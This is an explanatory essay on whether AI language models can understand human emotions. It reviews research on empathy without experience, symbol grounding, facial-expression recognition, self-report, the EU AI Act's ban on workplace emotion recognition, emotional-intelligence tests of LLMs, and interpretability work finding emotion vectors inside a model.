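When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings of how much the situations would hurt did not differ from those of a comparison group. The patients were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips in which someone was injured and the person's reaction could not be seen or heard, the patients gave lower pain ratings on average, disagreed more among themselves, and were less upset than the comparison group.

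The first two tasks may provide cues that the clips lack. People talk about burns and broken bones, so anyone can learn which are worse, and a grimace shows that something hurts. A silent clip shows only the injury, but most viewers can draw on memories of their own injuries to judge it. Simulation would then be useful when other evidence is missing, but it can't be the only method, or the patients would have failed at the descriptions as well.

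Judgements of pain were strongly related to emotional empathy among the patients, but not in the comparison group. Empathy apparently helps patients partly make up for never having felt pain.

Earlier research had found that seeing someone in pain activates some of the brain areas that are active when one is in pain oneself, and many researchers took this as evidence that observers simulate the pain. In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two of these shared areas, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in the patients too, even though they had no pain of their own to recall.

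The researchers suggested that these areas respond to how distressing a scene is, rather than to pain as such. Other studies have found them active in people who are grieving or have been socially excluded, so the patients may have drawn on similar experiences. However, more activity in the two areas went with more physical arousal only in the comparison group. The more empathic patients also showed more activity in regions that people use to take another person's point of view, perhaps to compensate for what they could not simulate.

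This evidence counts against a strict version of the second premise, on which nobody can understand a feeling without having had that same feeling. It is weaker evidence that a machine can understand feelings, because the patients have been sad, lonely and frightened, and could reason from those feelings. Similarly, the blind people who explained why a polar bear might be black had felt warmth on their own skin. No human being lacks all experience, as the premise assumes a language model does.

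### The psychopath who reads feelings

Psychopaths appear to have trouble both understanding and sharing other people's feelings, which makes them a poor example for those who often cite them to argue that understanding a feeling doesn't require sharing it. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy. The deficit in affective empathy was only slightly larger. The paper also describes the common theory, supported by some studies, that psychopaths know what their victims feel but don't care, which is supposed to explain how they can be so charming and manipulative.

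Research on people outside prisons and hospitals does not suggest that manipulative people are especially good at reading others either. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of about −0.35 with affective empathy, a clear but partial deficit. Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative approach to others, was correlated with lower affective empathy (−0.29) and very slightly lower cognitive empathy (−0.09). Some people may read others very well while feeling nothing themselves, but they aren't typical of manipulators.

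The studies measured empathy with questionnaires, so their results depend on how well people judge their own skill. Shukla and Upadhyay mention an earlier meta-analysis that found people's ratings of their own empathy reflect how much they want to empathise, rather than how good they are at it. Somebody who ticks "I can easily tell how others feel" may be wrong, and a psychopath might have reasons to tick it even if it isn't true.

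Burghart and colleagues' findings partly favour the second premise. They gave questionnaires to 315 volunteers and to 50 patients in a forensic hospital, which treats people who have committed crimes. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits tended to report less empathy. Part of this link was statistically explained by *alexithymia*, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Perhaps people who can't tell what they feel have less information for working out what others feel, as a simulation theorist would expect. But everyone filled in the questionnaires at about the same time, so the data can't show what causes what. The forensic patients also reported more psychopathic traits than the volunteers, but not significantly less empathy.

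Psychopathy is an imperfect test of whether one must have had an experience to understand it, because psychopaths have shallow emotions rather than none, and they have had a human body and upbringing. Their deficits in the two kinds of empathy still differ in size, which suggests that the two can vary somewhat independently.

### Arguments about learning from words alone

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that a computer cannot understand language. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rulebook prescribes and passes it back. His answers are so good that everyone outside takes him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a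 program is in the same position, since it also handles symbols only by their form.

A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what he was saying. Defenders of the reply think that a second, Chinese-speaking mind might then exist in the same head, which Searle found absurd.

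Whether or not Searle is right, his argument does not count against predictive understanding. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so they could include what a disappointed investor will do, and even the reasons. He argues that something would still be missing.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more characters that the learner doesn't know. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and thought it could be solved by connecting some symbols directly to things through the senses. Other words could then be learned from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from "a horse with stripes".

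This fits the blind participants well, since they already knew many words connected to the world when they learned about colour. A program trained only on text starts with no such words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, until it can impersonate one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

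Their story, unlike Searle's, implies that the machine will fail in ways anybody could notice. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so that prediction has not held up well. The models have an advantage over the octopus because they have read what thousands of people wrote about bears, while the octopus heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller might still say that the models don't grasp what a bear is, but they would need evidence other than bad answers.

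### What language models learn about bodily experience

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, work better with many colours, while the rest, such as an instruction manual, do not.

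Blind people, sighted people and the model all gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. An individual sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group. The figure was 0.59 for blind people and about 0.5 for the model's agreement with people, blind or sighted. Asked for reasons, a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the fairy-tale book, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one.

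That phrase is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a model's explanations. Blind people seem to reason from what the maker of an object wanted. The model may do the same, or it may have been trained on so much text about books and sweets that it hardly needs to. Hauptman and colleagues leave the question open but note that a few of the model's answers, such as its estimate for scrapbooking tape, were unlike anything a person would say.

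Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered many more concepts. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, concern no particular sense or body part. Others measure how much people experience a thing through a given sense, such as a flower by smell, or by moving a part of the body, such as the torso.

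The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. The results were best on the scales that mention no sense or body part:

| Type of scale | Comparisons of a model with people | Comparisons with no sign that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or body part | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

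GPT-4 did much better than the other models. It matched people on all seven scales that mention no sense or body part, on four of the six for the senses and on two of the five for movement. In a separate analysis of which words the models treated as similar, the OpenAI models resembled people less on movement than on the senses, but the Google models showed no significant difference between the two.

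The models did best on a group of scales that included pleasantness and excitement, which psychologists often use to describe emotions. A model can evidently learn from text that funerals are unpleasant and lottery wins are exciting. The harder case for emotion is *interoception*, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, such as the investor's stomach tightening. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on this scale much less than people agreed with one another, but GPT-4 came close to the human level.

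Training on images may have helped. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was greatest on the scales most closely tied to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The newer models surely differed from the older ones in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pictures. If pictures do help, though, part of the shortfall comes from missing data, which engineers can supply without giving a machine any feelings.

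These ratings also measure a fairly modest ability, which is reporting facts about people. A deaf person could report equally well that people experience thunder mainly by hearing. A model that gets the torso ratings wrong may lack a fact that people seldom write down, which is one of the explanations Xu and colleagues offer for the poor results on movement. High scores are evidence of predictive understanding and perhaps a little inferential understanding, but they would be the same whether or not the model had ever experienced anything.

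In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a weakness that tends not to show up in ratings. They gave the models abstract words, such as "justice", and asked for whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind, as psychologists had already done with people. For each word, the researchers counted how many answers concerned the senses and movement, how many concerned emotions and other inner states, how many were social and how many were merely associated words.

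The models gave more associated words than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated only 0.38 with the human pattern, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best correlation was 0.37.

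The human figure is somewhat inflated because it compares one group's average with another's. A single person who listed four things per word would also fall well short of 0.97. But averaging can't explain why all the models erred in the same direction.

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead had the models rate words directly on scales such as emotion, touch and morality, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models got 78% of the way to the human level when they rated the words and only 32% when they answered freely. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be part of the reason, since models without it were moderately closer to people, though they still had the same general profile.

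So a model may be able to identify "loss" as an emotional word and yet, when the investor mentions his loss, interpret it first in terms of profits and tax. This is a real limitation in an adviser, but it doesn't look like an inability to understand, because the model shows the knowledge as soon as someone asks for it.

People who lack an experience show a milder form of the same thing. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listing the features of animals mentioned fewer perceptual features than sighted people did. Having had an experience may affect what occurs to people unprompted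 more than what they can work out when asked. When the investor tells his wife that he is waiting for the market to recover, nobody asks her whether he is ashamed, so she has to think of it herself.

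## Whether emotions can be measured

Instruments can record an emotion's outward signs, but it is much less clear what anyone can conclude from the recording. For example, an investor's wife has to guess that he is ashamed, while his brokerage could film him and look for signs of shame in the video.

Engineers call this work *affective computing*, after a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Picard used the term for any computing that responds to emotion or tries to influence it. She wanted computers to recognise and express emotions, and she discussed whether they might one day have any. A good tutor notices that a pupil is frustrated and tries another approach, which an ordinary program does not do. Picard thought a computer would have to infer frustration from signs, as the tutor does, because it could not observe the feeling directly.

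### From a face to a label

Most systems that read faces rely on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into "action units", each a movement of one or more facial muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make the kind of smile people usually take to be sincere. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of studies that used the system, notes that the system only describes movements and has no terms for emotions. Someone has to add an interpretation to get from "brows lowered, lips tightened" to "angry".

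A microphone picks up the pitch, loudness and speed of a voice, a watch measures heart rate, and electrodes on the skin measure how well it conducts electricity, which depends on sweat. Taking these measurements requires no judgement, but interpreting them does. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues conclude that no bodily measure, or pattern of measures, reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions.

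Researchers therefore teach a program what the signs mean by giving it recordings, each labeled with an emotion word. The label may come from the person in the recording, from observers, or from the researchers themselves, who assume, for example, that snakes frighten people. A program trained on observers' labels learns how a person comes across, which may differ from how the person feels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) treats predicting one from the other as a separate problem.

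One commercial program, AFFDEX, illustrates the whole process. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* describes how researchers used it to measure interviewees' reactions. If it ran on the investor's laptop while he looked at his account, it would work roughly like this:

1. The built-in camera films him.
2. The program finds his face in each frame and locates points such as the corners of his mouth.
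3. It estimates which action units are active.
4. It matches combinations of units to emotions, using a fixed scheme.
5. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of seven emotions: anger, sadness, disgust, joy, surprise, fear and contempt.

Shame is not one of the seven emotions, so if the investor lowers his brows and presses his lips together, the program may well give him a high score for anger. A better camera would not help. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which describes an art installation that makes such errors visible, calls such output "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion". In an earlier validation study, AFFDEX was 73% accurate on pictures of typical expressions but only 55% accurate on video of moving faces.

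### Whether an emotion has a fixed sign

Treating a measurement of facial movement as a measurement of emotion would be reasonable if each emotion had its own expression. According to the *basic-emotion view*, which Ekman did most to develop, at least six emotions each evolved with a typical pattern of facial movement: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Supporters of this view don't expect to see the full pattern every time, since people hide or exaggerate their feelings depending on who they are with. But they expect the pattern for anger, for example, to appear often enough when people are angry, and rarely enough when they aren't, for an observer to tell who is angry.

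The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. On her *constructed-emotion view*, "anger" names a varied category of episodes with no single pattern in the face or body. The brain produces each episode by interpreting the body's state based on the situation, past experience and learned concepts. Someone might scowl at a rude driver and smile at an infuriating boss, and be equally angry both times. On the basic-emotion view, the smile hides the true expression of anger, whereas Barrett regards it as one of the ways people express anger.

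Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review tested the idea that faces reveal emotions. It drew on an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% for particular emotions. Three published figures for scowling in anger vary somewhat, but all indicate that angry people usually don't scowl. Barrett gave about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, but that figure includes partial scowls.

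Happiness doesn't always show on the face either. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled with raised cheeks, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

An observer also needs to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which most of the studies did not report. Suppose an office worker is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of them, and also scowls in 45 of the other 900 because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. She is then five times as likely to scowl when she is angry, but only 25 of her 70 scowls happen when she is angry, so a program that reported anger every time she scowled would be right about 36% of the time.

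Durán and Fernández-Dols, the psychologists who carried out the analysis behind the review, published a later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that emotions and their predicted expressions occurred together at an average rate of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. It pointed out that the association is about one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argued that the association would be even larger if the analysis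 had not excluded some relevant studies.

Both sides may be right, because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected, which is impressive to a theorist. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so it is not much use to a manager who wants to know whether one employee is angry.

Other evidence suggests that the connection is more than a local custom. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) reprints the abstract of a study in which Cowen and colleagues used machine learning on recordings of real-world behaviour. The study links expressions to situations, though, not to what people reported feeling. The basic-emotion view has also become less strict. Two of its defenders, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, accept in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions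 have no distinct facial expression, and they count voice, posture and touch as signals of emotion too.

Posed faces may explain why the connection between emotions and facial expressions looks much stronger than it is. When models posed anger for a standard set of photographs, 96.7% of them lowered their brows, according to *The spatial distribution of eye movements predicts the (false) recognition*. People who pose anger show what they think it looks like, and their expressions vary more when they act out a story. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues analysed 604 photographs of actors given detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. The actors showed the predicted expressions with even moderate reliability only for fear, happiness and surprise.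 Observers also judged the emotion differently when they read the scenario along with the photograph.

So Barrett seems to be right that a face alone reveals little about which emotion a particular person has. This supports the first premise less than it might appear to. If the meaning of a scowl depends on the situation, a machine has to record the situation as well. The investor's brokerage already has a record of what he paid for the share and of the fact that he opened and then closed the sell form, which may reveal more than his face does.

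### How accurate recognition systems are

Programs recognize posed expressions well. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a study in which FaceReader identified 88% of the expressions in two standard sets of pictures, compared with 85% for people. Spontaneous expressions are harder for both software and people. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* puts typical accuracy at 15% to 65% for people and 50% to 70% for software. The software is therefore unreliable, but people are no better, even though they have felt these emotions themselves.

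Despite this difference, research has relied heavily on posed faces. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain that psychologists confuse how well observers read someone's feelings with how they respond to an expression's appearance. A posed scowl can test only how observers respond to its appearance, because the person posing needn't be angry.

Many image collections contain both posed and spontaneous expressions. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found a significant number of posed pictures in the data it examined and warns that programs perform differently on the two kinds. This makes some recent scores hard to interpret. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 language models that can also process images. Four scored above 60%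 overall. Some exceeded 70% on the easier collections, but the best reached only about 50% on the harder ones, which include posed and spontaneous photographs from the web and stills of actors in films. Most models recognised happiness over 80% of the time, but nearly all failed on contempt.

Newer models do somewhat better. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) separates the emotions that people express in a video from those that the video evokes in viewers. For single videos, GPT-5.4 scored 70% on expressed emotions and 67% on evoked ones, but no model scored above 55% when comparing two videos. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best model did better than people on positive gestures (85% to 76%) but much worse on negative ones (59% to 77%). A system that is weaker on negative gestures would be most likely to fail with someone like the investor, who is trying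 not to look upset. Neither paper's scores separate acted clips from spontaneous ones.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tested language models on emotions that people had disclosed spontaneously in their own writing. No model exceeded 40% accuracy without further training. One reason is that the labels were much finer than "happy" or "sad". Another may be that the correct answer was the writer's own word for the feeling, so a model could match readers' impressions and still be marked wrong.

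Barrett and colleagues note that scientists compare facial movements with self-report more often than with any other measure. If a program labels the investor angry and he says he isn't, researchers count the label as an error, on the assumption that he knows whether he is angry.

### Whether people report their own feelings correctly

People's reports are the standard largely because nothing better exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no measure of the body or behaviour in medicine overrides what patients say about their current pain. If a patient says she is in agony but her pulse is calm, the pulse may be misleading.

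Reports of past pain are more doubtful. In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a study of patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and gave an overall rating afterwards. The overall ratings mostly reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes and hardly depended on how long the procedure had lasted.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people also make mistakes about experience they are having now. He and others argue that the area people see clearly at any moment is only one or two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, though most people believe it is wide. In his example about emotion, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks inward for the anger and concludes that it isn't there. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions,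 and that his wife can judge his mood from his face more accurately than he can by introspection.

If a woman says a man is angry and he denies it, it is hard to prove her right because no third measure can show which of them is correct. He might be irritable without feeling angry, or she might be misreading concentration. But if he snaps at her ten minutes later, her account has predicted something that his didn't. A machine that disagreed with someone about that person's feelings could become credible in the same way.

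Perhaps one adult in ten scores high on questionnaires for alexithymia, which is trouble naming one's own feelings. They may notice a tight stomach but be unable to say whether they are afraid, sad or hungry. The usual questionnaire relies on people recognising this trouble in themselves, so it may miss those who are confident but wrong about what they feel.

Other people may name a feeling but get it wrong. In 1974 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had an attractive woman approach men on a narrow suspension bridge that swayed 230 feet above a Canadian river. She asked each man to write a short story about a picture, then offered her telephone number in case he wanted to know more about the study. Nine of the 18 men who took the number called her, compared with two of 16 on a low, solid bridge nearby. The men on the high bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content. Dutton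 and Aron suggested that these men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction, an error called *misattribution of arousal*.

The samples were tiny, and men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may be bolder about calling strangers. Dutton and Aron addressed this by comparing men who had just crossed with others who had crossed and then rested, and again found a difference. Later evidence supports the general effect more strongly than their explanation of it. When Craig Foster and colleagues pooled 33 experiments in 1998, they found that arousal increased attraction even when people knew where the arousal came from. The broader theory behind the study held that people tell their emotions apart by finding an explanation for their arousal. Rainer Reisenzein's 1983 review of that theory found good support only for the claim that leftover arousal can intensify an emotion, so the men on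 the bridge may have been truly attracted to the woman and mistaken only about why.

People also have to predict their own feelings. The investor, for example, keeps his share partly because of how he expects to feel if he sells. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study, young academics expected to be much less happy for years if their university refused them a permanent post, but former candidates who had been refused were about as happy as those who had succeeded. If the investor is like the young academics, selling would hurt less than he expects.

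Linda Levine and colleagues attributed part of this result to the questions. They argued in 2012 that many studies asked people how they would feel about an event and later asked how they felt in general. A man who is miserable about his divorce may still be in a good mood. People's forecasts were considerably more accurate when both questions concerned the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies that ask the same question both times. The bias is probably real, but smaller than the early studies suggested.

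The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives the best defence of self-report. He accepts that people are poor at describing their inner lives in general, but thinks they can learn to describe a single moment well. In his method, a person carries a beeper that goes off at random times, and she notes what she was experiencing just before each beep. Hurlburt interviews her within a day, avoids leading questions and expects the first few attempts to be poor. When he and Christopher Heavey sampled 30 students this way, they found feelings in about a quarter of the moments.

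Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested the method together for a 2007 book, interviewing a young woman they called Melanie about her samples. Afterwards they still disagreed about how much of her account to believe. Even when two interviewers agree on what she said, that does not show that she was right. But outside evidence supports some kinds of momentary report. The Stanford entry describes an experiment in which people judged whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order. When they said they had run through the letters in between, their response times matched the length of the run.

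Nobody has a comparable check for shame. The psychologists who relied on trained introspection a century ago largely agreed on things like the faintest detectable sound, but their laboratories never agreed on the structure of emotion. When the investor says he feels bad looking at the price, he is probably right. His word for the feeling is less reliable, and so is his estimate of how long it would last if he sold. Whether he knows why he keeps the share is a separate question.

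### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains the rule and the European Commission's guidelines on it. The Act's preamble says that such systems lack a sound scientific basis and lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues identified the same three in 2019. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power, because an employee or a pupil can hardly refuse to be watched.

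If a system read employees' emotions correctly, the scientific objection would disappear, but many employees would probably mind the system more.

The guidelines treat hiring as part of work and admissions as part of education. They interpret the Act's exception for medical and safety purposes narrowly, so an employer can't use it to monitor stress or burnout. A system that detects when a pilot is tired doesn't need the exception, because the Act counts fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion. A program may also detect an expression, such as a smile, but may not conclude from it that the person is happy, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains.

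The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that predicts from employees' faces who is about to resign. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a program that transcribes meetings and infers emotions only as an extra feature.

*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) reports that the EU's ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU has since extended the same article of the AI Act to prohibit sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. These prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). California is moving towards its own workplace ban, according to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading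 tools at work* (Santiago, 2026).

Customers have less protection in the EU than employees do. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban does not cover a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. The Act classes such systems as high-risk. The investor's brokerage could therefore analyse his voice when he rings about his losses, but his employer could not do the same in a meeting. Neither would breach this ban by inferring his shame from his emails, because the guidelines exclude written text.

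## What language models represent about emotions

If the investor's brokerage wanted to infer his shame from his emails, it would probably use a language model. Whether that would work depends on whether the model understands his shame, which people tend to confuse with whether it represents shame or has it. A model *represents* shame if some pattern in its internal activity corresponds to the concept. It *understands* the investor's shame if it can work out from what he writes that he is ashamed and what he is likely to do about it. It *has* shame if it is itself ashamed of something. A crime novelist, for example, can represent and understand a murderer's guilt without feeling guilty.

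### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with tests that have right and wrong answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five of these tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

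The answer is relief. The test's answers are based on appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a way of evaluating a situation, and relief goes with something unpleasant ending. Experts chose the answers for another test, and the remaining three rely on psychological theory and earlier research.

The models averaged 81% correct over ten attempts at each test, while the people in the tests' original studies averaged 56%. The gap was 18 points on the two tests about identifying emotions and 30 points on the two about handling emotions at work. Most of these people were students, so 56% may not be typical of adults. The models date from around the end of 2024, and Schlegel and colleagues thought later ones might do at least as well.

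Models do well on emotion tests even when they have to write an answer instead of recognising a good one in a multiple-choice list. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports on a test that asks people to describe how characters in short scenes would feel. GPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, while the averages in France were 56 for men and 59 for women. However, the test gives higher marks for more specific and varied emotion words, which favours fluent writers.

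Another objection is that the correct answers on these five tests are open to dispute. Unlike some emotional intelligence tests, these don't accept whatever answer is most popular, which would reward a model for being typical. In one question, a colleague you like is in tears because he has been dismissed, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him and telling him that you may have time later in the week. The right answer comes from a theory of conflict management, and a kind and sensible person could easily disagree with it. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of psychology, so part of their lead may come from exposure to what psychologists recommend.

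The models' training data may also have included the tests, since the full questions for three of the five are available online. However, the models did best on a test whose questions are under copyright. This suggests that memorization isn't the main explanation for their scores, although copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, which is harder to do from memory. Other people rated 88% of the new scenarios as not very similar to any of the originals. When 467 people took an original test and its new version, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Their scores on the two versions were only moderately correlated (0.46), but the original tests are not very consistent internally, which limits how strongly any test could correlate with them. Despite the similar averages, one new version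 was far too easy, with an average score of 93%, and people averaged only 47% on the new test of blended emotions, compared with 68% on the original.

The most serious doubt is about ordinary conversation, where nobody asks a model to choose which of five emotions Alfonso feels. Schlegel and colleagues accept that real situations are more ambiguous than test questions, but suggest that a model could perform at its best every time, whereas people get tired or distracted. The free-association results of Chlapanis and colleagues make this doubtful, because emotions came up less often in models' responses than in people's. A model may correctly identify Alfonso's relief on a test and still answer his email with advice on applying for the supervisor's job.

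The tests are therefore good evidence that models can understand other people's emotions when asked, at least by the standards of Australia and Switzerland, where psychologists developed the tests. They don't show how the models arrive at their answers.

### How to find an emotion inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

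A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a long list of numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with a great many dimensions. The researchers wanted to know which way the arrow shifts when a text involves a particular emotion, and they found out as follows:

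1. They listed 171 emotion words, including "ashamed", "desperate" and "calm".
2. For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and so on.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They averaged this activity over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
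4. They averaged the results for all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which it varied, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They removed these directions from the result, because they probably have little to do with emotion.

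The calculation for an emotion *e* is:

dₑ = mₑ − m̄

vₑ = dₑ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · dₑ) uᵢ

Here mₑ is the average activity for stories about that emotion, and m̄ is the average across all emotions. Each uᵢ is an arrow of length one along one of the neutral directions, and uᵢ · dₑ is how far dₑ extends in that direction. Suppose stories about shame shift the activity by 3 units in one direction and 2 in another, and neutral dialogues vary mostly in the second direction. The calculation removes the 2-unit shift and keeps the 3-unit shift.

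Researchers call the result, vₑ, an *emotion vector*. They can measure how active it is on any other text by checking how far the model's activity points in its direction.

When Sofroniew and colleagues tried the vectors on a large collection of other documents, each was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main way the vectors differed closely matched how pleasant people consider the emotions. The researchers did not find this very surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might produce a similar map.

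In a more revealing test, the researchers gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user felt great after taking the drug and asked for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The user expressed no fear, so the vector seems to reflect the danger she was in rather than her mood.

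### Whether the model responds to meaning or to words

The painkiller test matters because many earlier studies used sentences such as "I was devastated". A researcher who finds a pattern for sadness in a model's response to that sentence may have found only a pattern for the word "devastated".

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested whether language models detect emotion in short scenes that contain no emotion words. One of the 96 scenes describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, ran the scenes through six small open models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones. The classifiers separated the two perfectly in every model. Emotional scenes scored an average of 0.999 for emotional content, while neutral scenes with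 similar detail scored 0.04, so the classifiers were not just detecting vivid writing.

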